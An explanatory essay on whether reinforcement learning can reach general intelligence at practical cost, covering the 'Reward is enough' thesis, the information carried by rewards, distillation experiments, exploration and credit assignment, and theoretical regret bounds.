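# Why reinforcement learning may need impractically long training to yield general intelligence, and the problem of transferring knowledge across domains

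## The claim that reward is enough, and three objections to it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behavior to get higher numbers later. The idea owes much to the study of animals, and a rat learning to press a lever for food is a useful comparison. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, traces his own part in it to animal learning theory. The best-known successes of RL are in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero program reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and the company's AlphaStar beat leading human players of the video game StarCraft II.

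Several of the people behind this work think that RL can produce general intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many settings, including unfamiliar ones, and they have raised money to try. David Silver, who worked on both programs, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, to reach superintelligence by RL. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Silver and Sutton made the general argument for such ventures in a 2021 paper with two colleagues. A critic can accept that paper's thesis and still doubt that anyone could afford the training, or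 that it would produce more than a system that plays games very well.

### A small example

As an example, a simulated robot has to find a charging socket in a building of nine rooms, arranged three by three. Under the definitions in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the *agent* is the robot's control program, and the *environment* is everything outside that program, including the robot's body. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, here the number of the room it is in, and selects an *action*: north, south, east or west. The environment then returns a new observation and a *reward*, a single number. In this example, the reward is 1 for reaching the socket, minus 0.01 for every move.

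The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. For nine rooms, the policy can be a table that lists the probability of moving in each direction from each room, but larger tasks usually need a neural network. An *episode* is one complete attempt, in which the robot starts in some room and continues until it reaches the socket or has made 20 moves. The *horizon* is the number of actions in an episode, though the word is also used for the time it takes before anyone can tell what an action led to.

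At the start all four directions are equally likely, so the robot moves at random. If it reaches the socket after 15 moves, the episode earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A direct route of four moves earns 0.96. The training method makes the moves in high-scoring episodes a little more likely and those in low-scoring episodes a little less likely. Over many episodes, the table comes to lead the robot to the socket by a short route, even though nobody tells the robot which door was the right one.

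In symbols, write Rₜ for the reward at step t and n for the last step. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

where "expected" means the average over whatever chance there is in the environment and in the policy itself. Some tasks have no last step. For these the usual device is a discount: a reward that lies t steps ahead counts at γᵗ of its face value, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps almost none. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, fold both cases into one formula by giving each step its own discount between 0 and 1. A discount of 0 cuts off everything that comes after it, and so marks the end of an episode.

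Chess fits the same scheme, except that all the rewards are zero until the game ends. Sutton explains in the AIhub interview that an agent such as AlphaZero therefore learns both a policy and a *value function*, which predicts the final reward from the current position, much as a player senses whether the game is going well.

Most of today's language models start with a different kind of training called *pretraining*, in which developers adjust a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The text provides the right answer at every token, and the model's guesses do not affect what it reads next. An RL agent gets only a score, and its actions determine what it sees, so a robot that never goes through the north door learns nothing about the room behind it. Silver and colleagues argue that this makes prediction insufficient for goal-directed intelligence,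 because a good forecast does not by itself select an action. They add that imitating human data may not take a system beyond what people already do. In their example, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. Silver's new company is based on the same view; The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge.

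### A hypothesis and a conjecture

*Reward is enough* presents a hypothesis about what intelligence is for and a conjecture about how to build it. Discussions of the paper can easily confuse the two, but addressing the question of training time requires distinguishing them.

The hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". To keep its hunger down, for example, a squirrel must tell good nuts from bad, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that would steal them. Nobody has to set perception, memory or social intelligence as separate goals, because the squirrel needs each of them to eat. On this view, any behaviour that maximises reward in a rich enough environment must exhibit such abilities. Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities will arise from maximising a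 reward that doesn't specify them, which goes beyond the truism that one can train a given behaviour by rewarding it.

On this view, almost any reward would be enough. Suppose an agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this well, it may need to classify pebbles, pick them up, store them and find its way to beaches. To do better, it may need to understand how waves and tides distribute pebbles, persuade people to help, and use tools and vehicles. To collect still more, it may quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machinery for collecting them, or build a corporation. General intelligence is the extreme case, in which one environment is so varied that pursuing a single reward means achieving a vast range of subgoals. "Reward is enough" also treats generalisation as an ability the agent would develop in such an environment, though a critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial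 intelligence* (2021) found the whole claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

Sutton's older *reward hypothesis* is a different claim. It holds that every goal can take the form of maximising the expected sum of a single number. Bowling and colleagues showed that a goal has this form exactly when the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard rationality conditions of utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences behave when the same step precedes each of two outcomes. They also point out that the reward hypothesis, together with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, implies that solving RL would be enough to build AI. That may well be right, but only in a very broad sense of "solving RL".

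Other critics object to the hypothesis on different grounds. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that a single number cannot adequately represent conflicting objectives, and that building general intelligence around one would also be dangerous. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximisation leaves much intelligent behaviour unexplained, and that the hypothesis revives behaviourism and the economists' model of people as wealth-maximisers.

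None of this bears on the paper's conjecture about how to build an agent that maximises reward, which the hypothesis leaves open. Silver and colleagues propose that the agent should learn this by trial and error. They conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence". If the conjecture is true, they say, it offers a complete path to artificial general intelligence. Their main example is AlphaZero. In Go, its reward was 0 until the final move and then +1 or −1. From this it learned opening sequences and how local battles interact across the board, and it tended to play safe when ahead. In chess, the same algorithm learned about piece mobility and king safety. Silver and colleagues also cite agents for Atari video games and robotic grasping, but they concede that all these settings are far narrower than those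 animals face.

"Reward is enough" offers no theoretical guarantee of *sample efficiency*, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. How fast and how far abilities develop will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others), and one can construct environments in which learning fails altogether.

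### Possible in principle, feasible in practice

Hanson complained to Sutton that the paper contained too little about how an agent builds a model of its world. In a significant concession, Sutton replied that the paper was about the problem, not methods for solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for opening a lock with a twelve-digit code. The reward completely specifies the best policy, since whatever maximises reward opens the lock. But an agent that tries one new code each second will need, on average, about 16,000 years. Reward is enough here in the sense of the hypothesis, but trial and error is too slow to be useful. The natural world gives more feedback than the lock does. An agent that collects pebbles poorly still gets some pebbles, and it can improve on its method. The hypothesis cannot settle how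 closely the tasks that matter resemble opening the lock or collecting pebbles, which is an empirical question.

In the beach example, an agent that picks up pebbles by hand earns a steady reward. To build the corporation, it would first have to spend a long time hiring, borrowing and negotiating, and it may well collect fewer pebbles during that time than it would have by hand. So even in this example, where the highest possible reward requires something like the corporation, a learner that adjusts itself a little at a time towards whatever has recently earned reward may never build one. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes a later version of the claim, that one reward signal may suffice if "optimised with great effectiveness", and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

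The obvious reply is evolution. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and say it has driven the emergence of natural intelligence. This is very strong evidence that reward can produce intelligence, but evolution took billions of years to do so, across an entire planet.

To say whether a training method is practical one needs some accounting, and two lines will serve:

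total experience = episodes needed × length of an episode

total cost = total experience × cost per step

Training length is the number of steps an agent takes, whether or not its experience is divided into episodes. Each step requires computing to run the environment, choose the action and learn from the outcome. In the physical world, steps also take time, wear out equipment and require paid labor.

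The pebble collector illustrates this, with invented figures. If one attempt at the pebble business lasts a simulated year at ten actions a second, it takes about 315 million steps. If the agent needs a million attempts, it needs a million years of experience, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ steps. At a ten-thousandth of a cent per step, that costs about $315 million, which a well-funded company could pay. If the simulator runs a thousand times faster than real time, and ten thousand copies run at once, training takes five weeks. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of steps or the bill. On a real beach, the agent can't learn faster than real time, so ten thousand robots would need a century, and the robots themselves would cost money. A modest change in any one factor can therefore make a reasonable project absurd, and changes in two factors multiply.

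### Where the objections bear

The simplest objection is that training would take too long. The total experience an agent needs depends on both the number of episodes and their length. Tasks that call for general intelligence, such as running a company or carrying out a research programme, have long horizons, so each attempt takes a long time. They may also need more attempts, if success is rare at first and the agent has to judge many actions from a single final score. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this worry and answer that an agent can also learn from signals other than the reward, such as predictions of its own observations. They concede that sample-efficient learning in complex environments is still an unsolved problem.

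A different complaint is that RL would yield only players of particular games. It concerns how hard each step of experience is to obtain. Developers can generate billions of steps in Go or StarCraft because a computer runs the whole environment, the rules are fixed, and a lost game harms nobody. If the abilities that make up general intelligence emerge only in environments that require them, games may provide the wrong experience, and the right experience may be available only in the real world, which lacks these advantages. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" lends this some support. As Sequoia Capital summarises it, the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. Sutton sees this as a reason to build agents that keep learning after they leave the laboratory. It is equally a reason to doubt that a simulator could ever replace the world, and so to doubt that the experience needed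 for general intelligence can be generated as easily as experience of games.

The remaining objection is that knowledge would not transfer or combine. A *domain* is a family of tasks that share rules, observations and useful knowledge, such as chess, algebra or driving, and *transfer* is the effect of learning one task on the learning of another. AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for Go and chess, but none of its knowledge of chess came from Go. Suppose there are 100 domains and each needs N episodes from scratch. Without transfer, the total is 100N. If experience in the first domain cut the need in every later one to a tenth, the total would be about 11N. Many tasks also call on two skills at once, and 100 domains form 4,950 pairs. If each pair needed N episodes of its own, the total without transfer would rise to 5,050N, not counting tasks that draw on three skills.

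Each of these objections could be right or wrong regardless of the others. If training steps took little enough time and compute, a developer could train an agent from scratch in every domain and would not need transfer. If transfer were good enough, slow learning might be tolerable, because the agent would have to go through it only once. An agent could also learn quickly and carry everything it learned from one game to the next without learning anything useful outside games.

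## How much information a reward carries

The number of episodes an agent needs depends partly on how much it can learn from each one. The twelve-digit lock is an extreme case. Someone who reads the code off a slip of paper can open the lock at once, while an agent that enters a wrong code rules out only one of a trillion possible codes. Information theory can quantify this difference.

Information is measured in *bits*. If a learner assigned an event probability p, seeing it happen provides −log₂ p bits, so less expected events provide more information. Heads on a fair coin provides 1 bit, and a one-in-eight event provides 3. The slip of paper provides about 40 bits, and a failed attempt at the lock provides just over a trillionth of a bit.

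### Seeing the answer and getting a grade

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that has to complete a sentence. Suppose the model gives the right word probability p. In pretraining, the text shows it the right word, which provides

−log₂ p bits.

In RL, the model picks a word and learns only whether it was right. It passes with probability p, which provides −log₂ p bits, and fails with probability 1 − p, which provides −log₂(1 − p) bits. Averaged over the two outcomes, a grade provides

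H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Here p is also the model's *pass rate*, the probability that its current policy succeeds in one attempt. An untrained model that chooses among 100,000 tokens has a pass rate of 1/100,000. Seeing the answer gives it 16.6 bits. A grade gives it 0.00018 bits on average, about 92,000 times less, because nearly every attempt fails and a predictable failure carries almost no information. At a pass rate of 1/2, both formulas give 1 bit, the most that a pass-or-fail grade can provide on average.

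| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 | 0.0015 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Pass rates below 1/100 take up only a hundredth of the width of a linear chart from 0 to 1, but an agent may spend much more than a hundredth of its training there. If every tenfold improvement in pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, then getting from 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 takes as long as getting from 1/10 to nearly 1, and a logarithmic scale shows the problem for RL more accurately. Three of the five tenfold steps between 1/100,000 and 1 lie below 1/100, so an agent that learned from grades alone would spend most of its training at pass rates where a grade provides less than a tenth of a bit.

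The assumption of equal compute may not hold, because the known scaling laws relate compute to a model's prediction error and do not directly establish how pass rates behave. For a model that already does well, going from 90% to 99% may take as much compute as all the earlier progress, in which case a logarithmic scale of failure rates would be more suitable. Even that would hardly help RL, because at a pass rate of 99% success is almost certain, so a grade again provides only 0.08 bits. Grades are most informative when the pass rate is near 50%, which is one reason developers match the difficulty of tasks to the learner and let game-playing agents compete against copies of themselves.

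### Long episodes

Grading a single word is an unrealistically good case for RL. A model solving a mathematics problem writes thousands of tokens before it gets a grade, so it receives H(p)/L bits per token in an episode of L tokens. Toby Ord works out the implications for current systems in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

In pretraining, a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens means each token can carry at most about 16 bits of information. Once a model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11. For most of pretraining, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each token carries about 3 bits. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Dividing capacity by tokens also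 gives 3 bits per token. The check is loose because a model may store less than its capacity, and Ord says he is somewhat surprised that the figures agree so well.

For RL, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A later version used about 23,000. Long software tasks need far more. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, allowed OpenAI's o3 model 16 million tokens per task, and Ord guesses that a million tokens of output would be typical at the limit of such a model's abilities. The comparison is then:

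10,000 tokens: about 30,000 bits from text, at most 1 bit from a grade

1,000,000 tokens: about 3,000,000 bits from text, at most 1 bit from a grade

Ord's summary gives a slightly more cautious factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. All these figures assume a pass rate of 1/2, which favors RL. At a pass rate of 1/100, the grade provides 0.08 bits, and the ratio for the shorter episode rises from 30,000 to about 370,000. The figures also assume that a token takes the same computing resources in both kinds of training, although a model has to generate its own answers one token at a time and can process existing text in parallel. Longer tasks increase the ratio further. Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, writes of models that learn to run month-long projects that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress".

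Rewards provide little information even over a whole training run. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each could provide at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly after pretraining, went through 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, that is about 660 kilobytes, less than many phone photos.

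Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a learner may absorb much less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board matters to hardly anyone. He still expects a gap this large to have practical effects, and his best guess is that RL produces depth in the tasks it trains and little breadth elsewhere. GPT-3 and GPT-4 picked up many abilities their developers had not aimed for because the pretraining text covered thousands of other topics, and Ord predicts fewer such surprises as RL takes over more of the training. He may be right, but the bit count can't establish this because it measures only the amount of information, and breadth depends on what the information is about.

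### Problems with the comparison

The two formulas do not quite compare like with like. At a pass rate of 0.9, seeing the answer appears to provide 0.15 bits and a grade 0.47, as if a grade could tell a model more than the answer does. That is impossible, because anyone who sees the answer can grade their own guess. The mistake is that −log₂ p covers only the case in which the model's guess turns out to be right. When the guess is wrong, seeing the answer also shows which of the other words was correct. Averaged over all cases, it provides

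H(p) + (1 − p) × U bits,

where U is the uncertainty that remains about the answer after the guess has failed. So the number of possible answers does matter. If there are only two, a failure gives the answer away, U is zero, and the grade is worth exactly as much as the answer. If there are 100,000, and the other 99,999 are equally likely, then at a pass rate of 0.9 seeing the answer provides about 2.1 bits against 0.47 for the grade. The correction leaves the untrained model's 16.6 bits as they were. It removes RL's apparent advantage at high pass rates, and it removes the gap entirely for yes-or-no questions. Most tasks that need general intelligence are not yes-or-no questions.

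Partial credit allows a reward to carry more information, up to log₂ k bits for a score with k levels. A 32-bit score could in theory provide 32 bits, though a model could probably extract only a few useful bits from it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay. Even 32 bits would be very little compared with 30,000 bits of text. Partial credit helps more when success is rare. If a program passes its whole test suite once in 1,000 attempts, a pass-or-fail grade provides 0.011 bits per attempt. If the number of tests it passes is spread evenly over ten levels, each attempt provides 3.3 bits, roughly 300 times as much.

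Developers could also grade each step of a solution, so that 100 steps might provide 100 bits, but then a person or program has to judge an unfinished answer. *RAPID* (2025), which presents an RL method for small language models, omits such grades and cites DeepSeek's experience that it is difficult to predict whether an answer is on the right track. Another option is written criticism. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), policies that received written critiques of their earlier failures converged in less than half as many steps, but the extra information again has to come from a critic that can tell what went wrong.

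Silver and colleagues use a definition of RL that allows a reward at every step. Without this intermediate feedback, they write, an agent could not learn from a very long or endless stream of experience. They also point out that an agent can learn from observations, and the same arithmetic applies. In the nine-room building, a robot that never reaches the socket still finds out which room lies behind each door it tries, gaining up to 3.2 bits per door. With enough of these observations, it can build a map and use it to plan. It can also learn by watching other agents.

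A value function helps in a different way, by letting the robot get much more use out of a rare reward. Once the robot knows that the room next to the socket is a good place to be, it can treat arriving there as a success, and then do the same for the room before that. This adds no information from outside, because the robot computes its estimates from rewards and observations it already has.

The ceiling of one bit per episode therefore applies to a learner that ignores everything except a final pass-or-fail grade. Many current methods for language models come close to this. They use a *policy gradient*, which favours the actions of high-scoring episodes as in the robot example, and they give every token in an answer the same credit or blame. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned from every move of a game, because it searched ahead from each position and trained its network to predict the moves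 the search ranked highest. Likewise, an agent whose pebble company goes bankrupt could learn a great deal from its accounts and its customers' complaints, if it had a method for doing so. Some environments offer less information, such as the lock, which displays nothing between attempts.

### What denser feedback buys

If RL is slow because rewards carry little information, richer feedback on the same task should speed it up. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this with *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token by how much more or less likely the teacher was than the student to write it. This is like a chess coach marking each of a player's moves. In ordinary RL, the player would learn only who won.

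In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, researchers improved an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family with 70 steps of ordinary RL on mathematics problems. They then used the improved model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original, which reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so in total it used 50 to 100 times less computing. Alibaba's team had earlier reported a similar result, in which distillation scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME after 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of RL.

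These savings are large, but much smaller than the bit count would suggest. Grading every token multiplies the possible feedback from an answer by its length, usually thousands of tokens, but the number of steps fell only by a factor of 7 to 10. The experiment also needed a teacher that RL had already trained. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that RL uses most of its computing to search for strategies that work, and that passing on a good strategy then takes little computing. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends sparse rewards for models capable of exploring and token-by-token grades for compressing the result into a smaller model. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) also train a teacher by RL without restrictions, then distil it into a student whose changes fit into a few kilobytes, because RL under such a tight limit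 often gives poor results.

It is unclear whether the student learns from the teacher's knowledge. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked whether teachers gave better grades to correct final answers than to incorrect ones. A teacher with 4 billion parameters misgraded about 31% of final answers. One with 235 billion misgraded 51%, because it gave low grades to nearly every answer, right or wrong. Students that trained only on the misgraded answers improved about as much as the others.

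Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher. They applied one fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability, and the student improved about as much as it had under a teacher. When they made the penalty larger wherever the student was less certain of the next token, accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 50.0%, against 35.1% for ordinary distillation. This feedback contains no information about which answers are correct. A likely explanation is that the small Qwen model already had most of the ability. It came with a mode for extended reasoning, which Ding and Zhang had switched off, and in the fixed-penalty run its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens. Whatever the explanation, how fast a model improves is a poor guide to the number of bits in its feedback.

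### Few bits, aimed at the task

The same difficulty arises for RL itself. A few hundred to a few thousand RL steps can take a pretrained model from barely managing a type of task to completing it nearly every time. Sometimes ten steps bring a clear gain, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. If information per token determined how fast a model learns, pretraining would bring faster gains than RL.

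One hypothesis is that a reward carries few bits, but those bits are about success at the task. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a solution succeeds. A proof may use "hence" or "therefore", for example, and training adjusts the model slightly for each such choice. For a developer who wants correct proofs, these adjustments are noise that can drown out the few that matter. A reward measures success directly, so under this hypothesis RL would supply far less information than pretraining but with a much higher signal-to-noise ratio.

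Some observations support this. A developer can select a model's successful answers and train the model to imitate them token by token. This gives thousands of times more feedback per answer than a grade does, but it generally works less well than a policy gradient. The noise can also do harm. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on its own unselected answers, which on average gave it nothing to learn, the model became worse at following instructions. This probably happened because each batch differed by chance from the model's usual behaviour, and training on those differences moved the model away from it.

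The hypothesis also draws on a familiar effect in pretraining. When developers reduce the size of each adjustment after a long run, the noise averages out better, so the model improves suddenly, within hundreds or thousands of steps. In pretraining, that improvement is spread thinly across everything the text covers. RL would concentrate it on one type of task, which would explain why the gains are often large on that type and small on others.

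This explanation is only plausible for now, and the several facts it covers may have other explanations. It also understates how noisy a grade is. A solution can reach the right answer by luck or through two errors that cancel out, and the policy gradient then reinforces the errors along with the rest of the solution. Such accidents average out only over many attempts.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a closely related argument and tests one of its consequences. If a model attempts a problem k times, the grades provide at most k × H(p) bits, and the rest of what it writes is noise for the task. Over repeated attempts, the features of an answer that go with success add up, and irrelevant features cancel out. A model that imitates worked solutions has no grades to separate the two, so it has to store both. What a model learns through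 RL should therefore take up much less room in it than what it learns through imitation.

To test this, Morris and colleagues froze a Qwen model of about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 added numbers, which together hold 208 bits. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitation reached 83%. With 120 added numbers, RL reached 95% and imitation 84%. The 13-number run produced about 90,000 grades (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes through the set), which could have provided more than 400 times as many bits as the added numbers can hold, so a shortage of reward information was evidently not the obstacle here. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

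The gain is smaller in a second set of experiments, where the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and training 13 parameters raises it only to 91.8%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raises the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter. Meta's Llama models generally need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen's pretraining text included similar problems. The experiments also cover only mathematical tasks.

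Thinking Machines Lab used a Llama model for its RL experiments for this reason. An adapter, a small set of added weights, learned as well with 3 million parameters as the full model did with 8 billion. The researchers had expected this, since 320,000 bits fit easily into 3 million parameters. But a small change in a model does not prove that it received little information. Yu, Liu and colleagues found in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* that on-policy distillation, which grades every token, also makes small changes to relatively few of a model's weights. Perhaps the changes are small in both cases because the model was already close to the behavior being trained.

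The signal-to-noise hypothesis requires a model that is already close to the desired behaviour, because well-aimed bits are enough if the model needs only a few, and a few bits can't teach it a language. On Ord's figures, pretraining on 10¹³ tokens offers about 3 × 10¹³ bits. At one bit per episode, RL would need 3 × 10¹³ episodes to match that, more than five million times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had. A model could surely learn to speak from a fraction of that information, but an untrained model would also get far less than one bit per episode, since it would write random tokens and fail almost every time. Even on the account most favourable to RL, then, a pass-or-fail reward can only refine a model that already succeeds sometimes. An agent that starts with no knowledge must get most of it from its observations, or from a reward that arrives much more often than once an episode.

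## Finding a rare reward and tracing it to the actions that earned it

An agent cannot learn much from a pass-or-fail reward until it comes across a success. Finding one is the problem of *exploration*. The agent then has to work out which of its many actions led to the success, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. Both problems usually get harder as episodes get longer.

### A lock with twenty digits

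The twelve-digit lock is one case of a lock with H digits and A choices for each, which gives a reward only if every digit is right. A random code works with probability 1/Aᴴ, so an agent that guesses at random needs about Aᴴ episodes on average. With twenty digits and ten choices for each, that is 10²⁰ episodes, or about 3 million years at a million attempts a second. An agent that never tried the same code twice would need about half as many episodes.

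If the lock instead clicks after each correct digit, the agent needs at most ten tries to find the first digit, ten more to find the second, and so on, so it opens the lock within about 200 tries. The code is as long as before and the final reward is as rare, but the agent can now find the twenty digits one at a time.

Feedback like the click can help even if it isn't a reward. If the lock visibly jams at the first wrong digit, an agent can remember where each jam happened and try a different digit there next time. An agent that ignores the jams and keeps choosing digits at random still needs 10²⁰ episodes.

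A test called Deep Sea, described in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), measures this difference. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. It earns a reward of 1 if it moves right at every step, which a random agent does on average once in 2ᴺ episodes. Each move to the right also carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so an agent guided by these small early penalties learns to go left, away from the reward. At N = 50, random play would take about 10¹⁵ episodes to earn the reward, though the grid has only 2,500 cells.

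Osband and colleagues ran three algorithms on grids from N = 10 to N = 50. Only Bootstrapped DQN performed well on the larger ones. It keeps several estimates of how good each action is and follows one for a whole episode. The estimates differ most for cells the agent has rarely visited, so following some of them leads it there. The other two algorithms explore mainly by adding randomness to single actions, which seldom produces fifty moves in the same direction.

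### Sharing out a single reward

In the lock, every digit of a successful attempt deserves credit, but most successes also include actions that did not help. For example, a company that makes a profit after a year has also made hundreds of decisions that did not matter and some that hurt.

A policy gradient deals with this by averaging. From one episode, it computes the estimate

g = (G − b) × [∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂|s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_H|s_H)]

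Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. Each term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the network's weights that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. G is the total reward of the episode, and b is a *baseline*, typically the average reward of recent episodes. The update makes the episode's actions more likely if G is above b and less likely if G is below b. Averaged over enough episodes, g points in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. In any one episode, however, the terms for useful, useless and harmful actions are all multiplied by the same G − b.

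A small example shows how much noise this adds. Suppose an episode consists of H choices between X and Y, each at even odds, and one shared weight controls how often the agent picks X. The reward is 1 if the first choice is X and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 1/2, G − b is +1/2 or −1/2, and each choice contributes a gradient term of +1/2 for X or −1/2 for Y. The first choice always adds +1/4 to g, because its gradient term has the same sign as G − b. Each of the others adds +1/4 or −1/4 at random, so their sum typically has a magnitude of about √H/4.

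So in an episode of H actions, the noise is about √H times as large as the signal, or 100 times as large when H is 10,000. Averaging over n episodes divides the noise by √n, so the agent needs about H episodes to bring it down to the size of the signal. Since each episode has H steps, total experience grows as H², and a horizon ten times longer requires a hundred times as much experience. This estimate is for a task where the agent already succeeds half the time.

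Horizons are long for language models. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a conversation of several turns can easily involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known game-playing systems.

A value function, which forecasts the final reward, can remove much of the noise. Each action gets credit for how much it changed the forecast, instead of G − b. In the example, a perfect forecast would change after the first choice and then stay constant, so only the first choice would get credit.

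A method called VinePPO estimates the forecast by returning to intermediate points in a model's solution, generating several new endings from each, and counting how many succeed. In experiments in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025), this made each round of training about five times slower, but the model needed fewer rounds. The method also requires an environment that can go back to an earlier point, which is easy with text but impossible with a real company. If no ending ever succeeds, every forecast is zero and no step gets any credit, so credit assignment can't begin until exploration has found a successful ending.

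### What theory guarantees

Directed exploration can require far less training than random play if the agent can keep a table of every situation, or *state*, it might meet. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) analysed an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action in each state. In its simpler version, the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The agent then acts as if these optimistic values were true, and either earns a high reward or finds that the value was too high and lowers it.

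Azar and colleagues measured success by *regret*, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. For S states, A actions and T steps in all, they proved that the regret of their refined version is, with high probability, at most about

√(HSAT) + H²S²A + H√T

leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that S and A are finite, that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the learner knows the horizon. If T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H, the first term dominates. It then matches, up to logarithms, a limit that no algorithm can beat on every environment of that size, which is what *minimax optimal* means. Converted into episodes, the first term implies that the average loss per episode falls below ε after about H²SA/ε² episodes. There is no Aᴴ in this formula. The lock that visibly jams has only about 21 states, one for each position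 and one for the jam, so a directed agent avoids the exponential search.

The condition on T is demanding. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a horizon of 100, H³S³A is 10¹⁶ steps. A later algorithm, MVP, removes this condition. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its regret is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors for any number of episodes.

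Long episodes may be less of a problem than these formulas suggest. Wang (2020) showed in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* that if the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the experience needed for tabular learning grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. This refuted a 2018 conjecture that the growth had to be polynomial. The H² in the X-and-Y example therefore comes from using a plain policy gradient, and a different learner might avoid it.

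These results are reassuring, but they all require the table. For a language model, the state is the entire text so far, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of twenty tokens. The number of states S is then about Aᴴ, so a bound polynomial in S no longer helps. Theory has made less progress in this setting. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings, and their book deals mostly with tables.

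An agent in a vast state space has to generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't. A good description of each state might make this possible. In the simplest version, the description consists of d numbers, or *features*, and the value of an action is a weighted sum of them. The agent then has to learn only d weights.

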